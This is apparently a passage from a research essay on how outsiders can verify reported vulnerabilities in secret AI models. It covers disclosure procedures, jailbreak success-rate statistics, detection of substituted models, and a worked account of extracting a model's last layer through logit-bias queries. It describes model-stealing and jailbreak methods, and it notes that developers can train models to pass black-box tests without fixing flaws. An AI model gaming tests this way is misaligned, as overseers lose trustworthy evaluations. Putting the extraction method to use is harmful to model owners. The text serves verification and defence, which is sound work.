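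There is less evidence about the theft of weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the security company Irregular, summarises a 2024 RAND report that the company's chief executive co-wrote, which identified 38 ways to attack a model's weights. A 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues lists 44 ways methods could leak. Both studies assess how feasible the attacks are, not how often they happen. The 20 experts in the 2026 study rated human weaknesses, such as employees who talk too freely, as highly feasible routes for every kind of attacker, from amateurs to governments.

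Every inspector with access to a model or its training data is one more person through whom it could leak. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes hypothetical cases in which government spies break into an evaluator's network, an evaluator leaves a password in an unsecured folder, and a contractor with a grudge leaks secrets. Something similar happened in 2023. In February, Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA language model with researchers who applied for access, and about a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The leak is good evidence against sending copies to many outsiders, but much weaker evidence against letting one inspector work on the owner's premises.

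### The case against unlimited secrecy

If a chatbot prints a woman's phone number, she may get unwanted calls. She can't search the training data to find out how the number got there. The company can, but it has a reason not to search thoroughly. Tlaie and Farrell argue that organisational bias and commercial priorities often constrain companies' assessments of their own models.

Secrecy also makes it easy to deny a true report. South and colleagues point out that a dishonest owner can invent its test results when the weights are private. It can also advertise an expensive model and serve customers a cheaper one. Negligence is just as hard to detect from outside. An owner that carefully removed medical records from its training data and one that never checked can publish the same assurance, and the public can't tell them apart until something leaks.

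In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 firms, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, defended publishing model weights. They argued that open models allow people to discover and fix vulnerabilities, while acknowledging "real and distinct risks". Publishing weights does let more people look for flaws, but the owner can't repair copies that others have already downloaded. Because publication is permanent, it is a drastic way to settle one disputed report.

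The law also limits secrecy. Under the European Union's directive, courts must dismiss a trade-secret claim against someone who revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. This exception may not protect someone who reveals a model's vulnerability, because a model can have one without anyone having done wrong. Governments can also make companies submit information as a condition of selling a product, as the United States did with Monsanto's pesticide data.

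### Protecting an asset or hiding an embarrassment

One way to tell good reasons for secrecy from bad ones is to ask whether disclosure would do harm even if the model worked as promised and all its training data were lawful.

| Feared result of disclosure | Would it still happen to the blameless owner? |
|---|---|
| A thief runs the weights or removes their safeguards | Yes |
| A competitor copies the training methods | Yes |
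| Strangers read personal records in the training data | Yes |
| A publisher objects that the owner passed on licensed articles | Yes |
| Customers leave because the safety filter doesn't work | No |
| Authors sue because the owner used pirated books | No |

The harms marked "yes" justify hiding the asset. The others come from people learning the truth about the product or the owner's conduct. The U.S. Supreme Court made a similar distinction in a footnote to its Monsanto decision. If disclosure reveals a product's harmful side effects and sales fall, the company loses money because the product is worth less to buyers, not because it has lost an advantage over its competitors. The loss therefore does not count as the taking of a trade secret.

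If an attack still works, publishing the method could hurt users because the model is still flawed. That is a reason to withhold the details until the owner has fixed the flaw, but not to deny that the attack works. An owner can also have both good and bad reasons for keeping the same files secret. If a dataset contains patients' records and pirated books, the owner may sincerely want to protect the patients' privacy and also be glad that secrecy hides the pirated books.

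### What the verifier should learn

Owners can limit these risks by letting the verifier learn whether the claim holds and as little else as possible. Tlaie and Farrell treat this as a problem of information flow, in which the authorised receiver, and no one else, should get only the required information. For claims about a model's test performance, South and colleagues suggest releasing the overall score and keeping the individual answers private.

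"Nothing else" can be defined exactly. A check reveals nothing beyond its true-or-false verdict if someone who knew only the verdict and the public facts could have produced a record that nobody could tell apart from the record of everything the verifier saw. Cryptographers define zero-knowledge proofs this way. A log of a thousand answers from a secret model fails this test, because nobody could have written it convincingly without the model. A bare "yes" passes, although it still reveals something, and many such verdicts together can reveal more.

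The verifier also needs a reason to believe a "yes" verdict. The check has to reject false claims even when a finder cheats to exaggerate an attack or an owner cheats to pretend a vulnerability is fixed. Relying only on the owner's word would protect the secrets but leave the claim unverified.

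## Who checks a reported vulnerability today?

Usually, a finder reports a vulnerability to the company that owns and runs the model, and the company's staff try to repeat the attack and decide whether the report is true. Coordinators and the platforms that run reward programmes also handle reports, but if the model is secret, they can generally only send it queries, as the finder could.

### One report from start to finish

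AI companies took the procedure from ordinary software, where it is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the owner about the flaw privately, and the owner gets time to fix it before anyone publishes it. In 2020, Spring and colleagues observed that researchers who attacked machine-learning models usually published without warning anyone. Some have since adopted this practice. According to Cattell and colleagues, the team that extracted training data from ChatGPT by making it repeat a word told OpenAI first and waited 90 days before publishing.

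Suppose the finder of the weapon-instructions template does the same.

1. *Intake.* The finder fills in the owner's form or writes to its security address. If the template works on several companies' models, the finder can also ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to contact them all.
2. *Triage.* An employee, or a contractor at a reward platform, decides whether the owner's policy covers this kind of flaw and how urgent it is. A report can end here without anyone having tested it.
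3. *Reproduction.* The owner's staff send the template to the model and grade the answers. They can load version 3.2 even if the public service has moved on, and they may be able to find the finder's original session in their logs.
4. *Fix.* The owner retrains the model, adds a filter or decides to live with the flaw.
5. *Publication.* The finder describes the attack in public, and the owner may or may not confirm it.

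An owner's acknowledgement proves only that the report arrived. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), a paper about software flaws that AI tools find, cites evidence that delivery, acknowledgement, acceptance and repair need to be counted separately.

Finders generally expect the owner to reproduce the vulnerability. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) describes sending AI providers the prompts, model responses and experiment identifiers so that the providers could try to reproduce the failures internally. The researchers kept the full transcripts in a restricted archive and offered reviewers a cryptographic commitment to it. An auditor could use the commitment to confirm that everyone had received the same unaltered files, but not to establish that the transcripts were genuine.

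An honest owner can also get the wrong answer. If an attack works in 5% of runs and a tester tries it ten times, there is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that it fails every time and the tester truthfully reports that it did not reproduce. When an owner rejects a report about ordinary software, the finder can publish it and let other people try the attack on their own copies. With a hosted model there are no other copies, and the owner may already have changed the only one.

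### Which reports owners will consider

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Yangheran Piao, Jingjie Li and Daniel Woods of the University of Edinburgh surveyed the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, taken from product lists by the research firm Gartner. They looked for the policies on vendors' websites, on reward platforms and through search engines. For 96 vendors (36%), they found no way to report a vulnerability, not even a security email address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Among companies that supply models, about half mentioned AI vulnerabilities and only 8% had no reporting channel.

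The researchers then counted how many policies explicitly accepted or excluded each kind of AI flaw. In the table, prompt injection means planting text that a model wrongly processes as instructions, and a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
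| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

These figures come from small samples. The 80% acceptance rate that Piao and colleagues report for adversarial examples is four policies out of five. Also, a policy that does not mention AI vulnerabilities does not necessarily mean the company will reject reports of them. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has no mention of them in its policy but has patched one that involved prompt injection.

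Still, the weapon-instructions template is a jailbreak, and most of the policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them. Google's explanation is that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. This makes sense for a programme meant to protect customers from intruders, but it is less reassuring to a customer who relied on the model to refuse. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation make up 41% of the publicly reported AI incidents that the researchers examined, but only 5% of vendors accept reports of them.

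Five vendors exclude flaws they can't reproduce. Meta's wording rules out problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". A strict reading would exclude the weapon-instructions template, which fails in 70% of runs. Some vendors make exceptions for finders who provide strong evidence.

The survey covers policies up to August 2025, which don't show what happens to a report after it arrives. Piao and colleagues also could not see private reward programmes or internal testing, so their figures don't show how often owners rerun an attack or how often they get it right.

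### What the forms ask for

An owner that wants to repeat an attack needs to know how the finder did it. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that they collect very different amounts of information. A form that OpenAI runs through the reward platform Bugcrowd has seven fields, while the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, has 53. The researchers also listed the kinds of information a form might collect, including steps to repeat the flaw, supporting evidence, other software involved and the access an attacker would need. The four forms run by AI developers covered between 8 and 12 of these. MITRE's covered 19, and a framework from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, covered 21.

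Owners can work with short forms partly because they can look up missing details themselves. Some developers asked the researchers for a better way to identify the session where a flaw appeared, such as an automatically generated link. Such a link would help the owner find the exact conversation and its settings, but it wouldn't help a verifier who can't read the owner's logs.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, who disagreed about how long a reporting form should be, with finders wanting short forms and recipients wanting detail. The researchers' own system, FLARE-AI, is a compromise. Its form has up to 30 fields, six of which are required, including the system's name and a description of the flaw and its effects. Reproduction steps, session identifiers and statistical measures are optional, so a finder can file a complete report without explaining how to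 rerun the attack.

FLARE-AI can send one report to several developers, coordinators and public databases at once. This makes it harder for a single owner to suppress the report, but most recipients still can't inspect the model's internals. For some flaws, they can't see the evidence either. For example, it may be illegal for a finder to keep or submit sexual images of children that a model produces, so FLARE-AI blocks such reports and directs the finder to the proper authorities.

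### The dispute over CVE identifiers

If an owner rejects a report, the finder might hope for an entry in the CVE catalogue. Spring and colleagues explain that when US government rules require agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, people usually take this to mean those in a national database that accepts only flaws with CVE identifiers. Many commercial scanners also rely on these identifiers, so a flaw without one is easy to overlook.

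Spring and colleagues considered what would happen if machine-learning flaws got CVE identifiers, as software flaws do. Their first hypothetical case was a flaw in an algorithm, gradient descent, which is the standard way to train neural networks. CERT/CC had already published a note warning that attackers can fool classifiers trained this way. The researchers checked the flaw against each clause of the CVE rules of the time and concluded that it seemed to deserve an identifier. But nobody owns gradient descent, so nobody could be told to fix it. The usual severity score was also the maximum, 10 out of 10, because it reflects the worst plausible use of the algorithm, such as steering a car. Several people at CERT/CC, including some of the researchers, preferred to call the problem a general category of weakness.

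The researchers then considered giving identifiers to trained models, using the T-shirt attack as their example. A model has a version and a publisher, so the advice can be more specific. For instance, an operator whose detector misses people in patterned shirts could switch to infrared cameras. The researchers expected at most several hundred such entries a year, compared with about 20,000 for all software in 2019. They worried that academics might stop sharing their models if an identifier seemed like a criticism. They made no recommendation for or against the idea.

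NVIDIA thinks identifiers belong to frameworks and applications. Before giving one to a model, it would ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaches security, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. It expects the answer to both questions to be no in almost every case. NVIDIA has an interest in that answer because it releases its own models and sells chips to companies that build them. But its proposal wouldn't exempt all its products, since its software for running models would still get identifiers.

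The second question is a good one, but I doubt that "no" is the usual answer for a well-specified claim.

 If the weapon-instructions template works on version 3.2 and fails on version 3.3, an identifier would tell customers which version to stop using.

A catalogue identifier would not prove that anyone had rerun the attack. Under the rules that Spring and colleagues studied, if a product's owner called something a vulnerability, the catalogue had to treat it as one. In other cases, the organisation issuing the identifier had wide discretion.

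The CVE Program also has little time for difficult cases. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported in August that AI tools were flooding the programme with reports of software flaws. GitHub, one of more than 530 organisations that can issue identifiers, had already published over 7,000 that year. Many early reports were wrong. Most later ones were valid, but the bad ones had become so convincing that, according to GitHub's Madison Ficorilli, fixing the supposed flaw can be easier than checking it. Officials said the programme's funding was sound again after its contract nearly lapsed in April 2025, but board member Katie Noble doubted that the programme could keep up with the reports.

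The programme has recently let OpenAI and Anthropic issue identifiers, on a trial basis, for flaws that their models find in certain software. This doesn't settle whether the models themselves should have entries.

### A case in which the owner confirmed the attack

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of several OpenAI models by sending ordinary queries. OpenAI helped them confirm that the attack worked.

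A language model turns a prompt *p* into a list of *h* numbers, called its hidden state. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix **W** to give every token in the model's vocabulary a score, called a logit:

$$z = \mathbf{W}\,g(p)$$

Here *g*(*p*) is the hidden state and *z* is the list of scores. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state, so the scores can't vary freely. One version of Meta's LLaMA, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. If a model had three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, each list of scores would be a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points would lie on one plane. Any two points not on the same line through the origin would be enough to work out the plane.

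The same applies to a large model. The attacker collects more than *h* lists of scores and counts how many are independent, meaning not combinations of the others. The count stops rising at *h*, which reveals the size of the hidden state. Rounding errors make the count inexact, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the point where the variation in a new direction drops sharply to almost zero.

The researchers first tested this on six open models whose sizes are public. For five of them, the estimate was within one dimension of the true size. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, and then found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. The same calculation also yields the matrix **W**, except for an unknown change of coordinates. Some of that uncertainty is unavoidable because models with different internal coordinates can give identical outputs.

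OpenAI's interface did not reveal all the scores. It gave the log-probabilities of only the most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. By adding a large bias *B* to an unlikely token *i*, an attacker could push it into the visible list beside a likely token *r*. Two log-probabilities in the same reply contain the same normalising term, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

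$$z_i - z_r = \log p_i - \log p_r - B$$

Repeating this across the vocabulary gives a full list of scores relative to *r*. Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and found hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048. They recovered only the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo, and estimated that extracting its full last layer would cost under $2,000.

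The researchers got OpenAI's approval before extracting any layers, confirmed the results with the company, and then deleted the data. OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. In the abstract, the researchers give the sizes of ada and babbage but not of gpt-3.5-turbo, so readers have to trust them that the unpublished number was right.

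This claim was unusually easy for OpenAI to confirm. It could compare the recovered numbers with its own files, without any dispute over how to grade an answer, and it could respond by changing the interface without retraining a model. The researchers were also well connected, with nine of the 14 working at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI. Other researchers have had less success. Piao and colleagues mention a team that reported a flaw in several commercial language systems but got little response, and most of the providers didn't fix it.

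Anyone can repeat the tests on the open models, so the evidence did not rest entirely on OpenAI's word. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) has since extended the method's analysis one layer deeper. But the data has been deleted and the interfaces have changed, so an outsider could not easily check the original result for ada now.

FLARE-AI's sample report is based on this attack, and it shows how easily a report can be unclear about what was proved. It names GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system but describes the extraction of full layers from ada and babbage. A verifier who tested only GPT-3.5-Turbo would not be checking the extraction that the report describes.

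### An independent adjudicator

If the model's owner dismisses a report, the finder can go to the press or to court. Cattell and colleagues cite the lawsuit that *The New York Times* filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and note that smaller parties often lack the newspaper's money and audience. They propose a panel of independent adjudicators instead.

Under this scheme, the owner publishes a document describing the model's purpose, expected performance and known flaws. The finder submits sample inputs and the outputs the model should not have produced. The owner first checks whether the samples support the report, and then whether the behaviour violates the published document. If the owner rejects the report, the finder can appeal to the panel.

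Suppose the owner of the chat model says that the finder picked the worst transcripts and that the true rate is 2%, not 30%. The panel can ask the owner for supporting data. If the data are sensitive, the panel can study them without publishing them, and it decides with the owner how much the finder may see. If the data don't refute the report, the panel can recognise the flaw, which starts the repair process. The CVE Program and the bug bounty platforms Bugcrowd and HackerOne provide precedents for such appeals.

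Longpre and colleagues describe a trial of the idea at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference. Participants received detailed documentation of a model's purpose and limits, prepared statistical reports, and took disputes to an independent panel. The trial suggests that the procedure can work when everyone has agreed to it. A real dispute would be a harder test because the owner might lose customers if it lost the case.

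The panel would also depend on the owner for evidence. An owner that wanted to mislead the panel could hand over results from a patched model, or only the runs in which the attack failed. To rule this out, the panel would need to run the attack itself on a model it knew was the right one.

### Legal protection for finders

Finders also take a legal risk. Testing an attack can break a service's terms of use, and the owner may be able to close the finder's account or sue. A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow stated rules. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mention AI vulnerabilities and 18% of those that don't. Cattell and colleagues consider it essential that independent researchers who look for flaws in models get legal protection similar to that for good-faith security research.

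An owner's promise can't bind other companies or make it legal to possess illegal images, and the owner writes the rules that finders must follow. Some programmes are open only to people the owner invites, as Anthropic's reward programme for model safety was when Longpre and colleagues described it. Cattell and colleagues warn that researchers who need an owner's permission may lose some of their independence.

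A safe harbour that protects only the person who discovers a flaw would also leave out whoever checks the report. A verifier might have to send the weapon-instructions template hundreds of times to measure its success rate, which would look much like an attack in the owner's monitoring software.

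## How much can an outsider verify by querying the model?

A verifier with only a customer account can send the weapon-instructions template to the chat model, grade the answers and count the breaches. If the template works as often as the finder says, a few hundred runs will show it. If it fails every time, the result is harder to interpret, because the flaw may be gone, the owner may have blocked only that prompt, or the account may be getting answers from a different model.

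### A sound test

The finder claims that the template works on version 3.2 in at least 30% of runs. Before sending anything, the verifier should write down:

- the version, the settings and the channel (website or programming interface);
- the list of weapon requests that will go in the template's gap;
- the grading guide, including what to do with half-finished answers and error messages;
- the number of runs, *n*;
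- the result that would confirm the claim and the result that would refute it.

Fixing *n* in advance prevents a finder from inflating the success rate by choosing when to stop. Suppose an attack works in 10% of runs. A finder who tries it up to three times and stops at the first success has a 27% chance of getting one, and can then report a success rate of at least one in three.

Say the verifier does 200 runs and finds 54 breaches, or 27%. They should report this as an interval, because another 200 runs would give a slightly different count. With *p̂* as the observed rate, the usual 95% interval is

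$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = 0.27 \pm 0.06$$

so the true rate is probably between 21% and 33%. Getting the margin down to three points would take about 900 runs.

The interval includes 30%, so the result is compatible with the claim but doesn't prove that the rate is at least 30%. More runs might not help, because if the true rate is exactly 30%, the whole interval will almost never lie above 30%, however large *n* is. The parties would do better to agree beforehand on a lower threshold that would still matter, such as 20%. These 200 runs are enough to establish that the rate is at least that high.

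Now suppose the verifier does 50 runs and they all fail. At a true rate of 30%, the probability of that is 0.7⁵⁰, or about 2 in 100 million, so the claim is false for whatever the verifier tested. But a weaker attack could still work. One with a 5% success rate fails 50 times in a row about 8% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from an attack that works in 1% of runs, the verifier needs

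$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

which means 299 runs. As a rule of thumb, *n* failures and no successes let the verifier rule out rates above about 3/*n*.

These formulas assume that runs are independent, but repeating the same requests can violate that assumption. Suppose the model always answers 6 of 20 weapon requests and always refuses the other 14. Sending each request ten times gives 60 breaches in 200 runs, but the verifier has tested only 20 different requests. The margin of error for the breach rate across weapon requests in general, estimated at 30%, is therefore about 20 percentage points rather than 6.

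Grading errors matter most when breaches are rare. If a grader wrongly marks 2% of harmless answers as breaches, an attack that succeeds 30% of the time will appear to succeed about 31% of the time, which barely changes the result. But a model that never breaks the rule will appear to break it in 2% of runs, so it would wrongly fail a test that allows breaches in at most 1% of runs. Someone should therefore read every answer the grader marks as a breach.

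### Why identical prompts get different answers

In practice, a model's answers vary even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token, so a verifier still needs statistics. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on the same model at this setting produced 80 different outputs.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With four digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1000, because rounding removes each 0.4, while 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1001. The order of additions inside a model depends partly on how many other customers' requests the server is processing. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice.

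*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared the output of two small open models run on the researchers' own machines with the output of commercial services offering the same models. Across 100 prompts, the answers never matched exactly. So if an owner reruns a finder's prompt once and gets a different answer, that does not show that the finder lied.

Rounding alone probably has little effect on an attack's average success rate, but faults in the serving software can change it substantially. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that kept the model from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. The model sometimes answered English prompts with Thai or Chinese characters. A jailbreak tested in those weeks might have had a different success rate even though the weights were unchanged.

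The owner may also update the model during the test. If the template works in 32 of 100 runs on Monday and 1 of 100 on Thursday, the combined rate of 16.5% describes neither version. Verifiers should record the time of every run and compare each day's results before pooling them.

### A fixed flaw or a blocked prompt

An owner can make a reported attack fail by adding a filter that blocks the template's wording. All 299 of the verifier's runs then fail, even though the model behind the filter is as vulnerable as before. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone who can only query a system can't study its filter separately from the model.

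Changing the prompt can give the verifier some idea of whether the owner has fixed the vulnerability. If the original template's success rate has dropped from 30% to zero but reworded versions still work in 28% of runs, the owner has only blocked a prompt. The verifier can also put a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe, in the template's gap. A refusal suggests that something is reacting to the template itself, though the owner could have trained the model to do that.

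The finder should withhold some variants from the original report, because an owner can block every example it receives. The finder can publish a salted hash of the withheld list before the fix, to show later that they didn't invent these variants afterwards.

Even with a good set of variants, random testing can miss one that works every time, and an attacker who finds that variant will use only that one. Suppose the verifier picks a variant at random for each run, and all 299 runs fail. This is good evidence that the average success rate across the set is below 1%. But if one of 200 variants always works and the rest never do, the average is only 0.5%, and the verifier has about a 22% chance of missing the one that works.

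### Owners who recognise the test

A dishonest provider can treat testers differently from customers. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that compares incoming prompts with known test questions, sends any matches to the model it advertises and sends everything else to a cheaper one. An owner who has received a vulnerability report could similarly watch for the reported prompt and send it to a different model. Coordinated disclosure makes this easier because the finder has told the owner exactly which prompt to expect.

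As a precaution, the verifier can run the same test from an account that the owner knows is the verifier's and from ordinary customer accounts. If the template works in 2 of 100 runs on the known account and 29 of 100 on the others, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Equal rates are less informative, because the owner may have recognised the prompts rather than the account. Hundreds of weapon requests are also conspicuous, and even an honest owner might block all the accounts as a security measure.

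### Is it the right model?

Providers can save money by substituting a smaller model or a quantised copy, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Cai and colleagues tested several ways to detect this from outside.

| Method | What they found | How a provider can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model what it is | It often named its family, but gave correct details such as its size less than 5% of the time | Instruct it to claim another name |
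| Train a classifier to recognise its writing style | About 50% accuracy on quantised copies, the same as guessing | Quantise the model |
| Compare exam scores | On one general-knowledge test, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its quantised copy 77.8% | Send known exam questions to the real model |
| Test whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution | Weak on smaller models; on larger ones, no better than chance when 20% of answers came from a quantised copy | Mix answers from both models |
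| Compare the reported token probabilities with those of a trusted copy | The strongest signal, despite small differences between machines | Stop reporting the probabilities |

Quantised copies are hard to distinguish from the original model because they behave so much like it. Classifiers that told unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy in earlier research failed on these copies.

Unofficial resellers often seem to substitute a different model for the one they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints (each a named model as sold by a particular service) from three resellers that offer access to well-known models without the official providers' regional restrictions. They sent each endpoint a set of prompts and compared its answers with a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 did not match the advertised model. In a trial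 with known models, the method wrongly flagged 3% of genuine endpoints and missed 5% of substitutes, so most of the eleven mismatches are probably real.

An endpoint identified as the right model may still be unsuitable for checking a vulnerability. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, yet they averaged 37% on a medical exam where Google's own service scored 84%. When a jailbreak reversed the letters of a request, the answers from Google's service scored 0.90 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, while the resellers' scored about 0.67. A verifier who used one of these resellers would therefore have underestimated the attack. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why the resellers' versions behaved differently.

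*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest test, which asks a model to make simple random choices, such as picking a number or a colour. Each model gives some answers more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. The verifier asks each of five questions 50 times and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source. At 250 queries, the test is small enough to run before every check.

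Suppose the real model picks 7 in 600 of 1,000 answers and the suspect picks it in 15 of 50. If they were the same model, the chance of a gap at least this large would be about 3 in 100,000. This chance is the question's *p*-value. The verifier combines the five *p*-values as follows:

$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\!\big[\pi(\tfrac12 - p_j)\big], \qquad p = \frac12 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan T$$

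A very small *p*ⱼ makes its term enormous, while a *p*ⱼ of 0.5 adds nothing. One revealing question can therefore be enough. In the example, if the other four *p*-values are all 0.5, the combined *p*-value is about 0.0005. (Miao and colleagues round any smaller *p*ⱼ up to 0.0001 first.)

Miao and colleagues tried this on 16 current models, substituting each one for each of the others. For the four models whose accuracy they reported in detail, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five cents per check. In simulations, it could also estimate what share of answers came from a substitute. This looks much better than Cai and colleagues' results with mixed answers, but Miao and colleagues did not test any model against its own quantised copy, and their simulated provider did not try to recognise the questions.

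The test is also sensitive to settings. When the researchers told DeepSeek Flash to answer in lowercase, the test rejected it as a match at least 99% of the time, although the model was the same. A company's chat product has its own system prompt, so it could easily fail a comparison with the bare model.

Miao and colleagues' test needs a trusted source of answers, which for most secret models is the owner's official service. That works well for catching a reseller, but when the owner is the suspect, the verifier has a bigger problem because there is nothing independent to compare the service with. The verifier can store the service's answers on the day of the report and compare them with later ones. A difference would show that something had changed, though not whether it was the weights, the system prompt or the serving software.

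### Recomputing the answers

A verifier who has a copy of the weights can check the computation itself. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this that tolerates rounding differences.

1. While the model writes, the provider looks at the activations (the numbers that the model computes internally) in its last layer. For every 32 tokens, it records the 128 largest values and their positions. Rounding mostly disturbs small values, so the large ones are stable.
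2. It encodes them as a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes, and sends this fingerprint with the answer.
3. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer through their own copy of the model and checks that the largest values agree within a set tolerance.

Checking a text is faster than generating it, because a model writes one token at a time but can read a whole text at once. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained with the help of computers that its developers did not control, reports that checking is up to 100 times faster. In their own experiments with TOPLOC, Ong and colleagues detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. Karvonen and colleagues, who propose a competing method, say that TOPLOC's fixed thresholds miss smaller changes such as quantisation.

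TOPLOC has another weakness that matters more for vulnerability claims. The fingerprint shows that the model processed a text, but not that the model wrote it. An owner could write a refusal to the weapon request themselves, run it through the real model and get a valid fingerprint.

Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by repeating the random draw as well. Common serving software picks each token by adding random noise to the model's scores and taking the highest total:

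$$t = \arg\max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i)$$

Here *ℓᵢ* is the score of token *i*, *T* is the temperature and *gᵢ* is noise generated from a starting number called the seed. A verifier with the same weights, prompt and seed should get almost the same tokens. In the experiments, more than 98% matched, and when they differed, the provider's token was usually a close runner-up. A typed refusal would contain many tokens ranked far from the top. Within 300 tokens, the method reliably detected copies quantised to four bits per weight. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the provider and verifier used different hardware. For one model, the test did not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0.

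The owner must not choose the seed after seeing the prompt. If the template works in 30% of runs, about 70% of seeds give a harmless answer, and the owner could pick one of those.

Karvonen and colleagues also propose a check that compares compressed activations instead of tokens. It needed only two tokens to detect the four-bit copies, but it doesn't test how the model picked its tokens, so like TOPLOC it can't catch a typed refusal.

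Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that these methods need the weights, the seed and the full prompt, including any hidden system prompt, which a customer of a closed service never has. Song's alternative is to attach a cryptographic proof to each response. Recomputation is useful for open models, or for an inspector the owner trusts with the weights.

### Are queries enough for an audit?

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone aren't enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they can easily miss a jailbreak or a backdoor. Auditors who have the weights can use gradients to search for failures, or briefly retrain the model to see whether it has dangerous abilities it normally doesn't show. Developers who know what a black-box test contains can also train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying problem.

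In 2021, Google told European lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more modest case for queries, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaving open when auditors need more. Queries work on any kind of model, carry less risk for the owner and produce evidence about the system itself rather than its paperwork. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice, which goes too far because a provider can easily recognise a test and answer it with another model.

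Someone checking a jailbreak watches what the model does. Tlaie and Farrell's comparison of black-box evaluation to asking a machine whether it is safe is therefore unfair to this kind of check. They themselves list testing a model's safeguards with hostile prompts as requiring only queries, and looking for backdoors through gradients as requiring some access to the internals.

Casper and colleagues' argument is mainly about finding unknown flaws. A verifier with a vulnerability report has an easier job, because the finder has already found an input that triggers the flaw. The argument applies fully once the owner claims to have fixed the flaw, because the verifier then has to search for inputs that still trigger it.

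### What queries can settle

Queries can prove that an attack works on a live service, even if the owner is hostile. If a verifier counts 54 breaches in 200 runs from an ordinary account, the owner can't blame them on filters or special treatment, because those would have lowered the count. The owner could say that the account was getting the wrong model, but that would mean admitting it served a customer a vulnerable model under the advertised name.

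Failed attacks prove less than successful ones. They can refute a claimed success rate of 30% for the current service, provided the owner hasn't treated the verifier differently from other users. But they can't show that the finder was wrong about last month's version, which the verifier can't query if the owner has withdrawn it.

An outsider can easily disprove an owner's claim to have fixed a vulnerability by finding one reworded attack template that still works often enough. To confirm the fix, the outsider has to assume that the variants they tried resemble the ones attackers will try, and that the owner runs the same model and filters for everyone. An owner who wants customers to rely on the fix will therefore have to give someone access to more than the model's answers.

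## Can an independent inspector check the claim under a duty of secrecy?

An owner that won't publish its model can still show it to someone who has promised to keep it secret. This inspector can do things a customer can't, such as loading the exact version named in the claim, searching the training data or tuning a new attack against a repaired model. Everybody else has to trust the inspector's report. How much trust it deserves depends on who chose the inspector, what the owner let them see and who decided what they could publish.

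### From report to verdict

Suppose the chat model's owner announces that version 3.3 fixes the weapon-instructions flaw, and that no rewording of the template now works in more than 1% of runs. If the finder doubts this, the two could settle the matter as follows.

1. The finder and the owner choose an inspector who knows how to attack models and has no stake in the result.
2. The inspector signs a confidentiality agreement. It names the claim, the files the inspector will see, who pays, and the grounds on which the owner may remove material from the final report.
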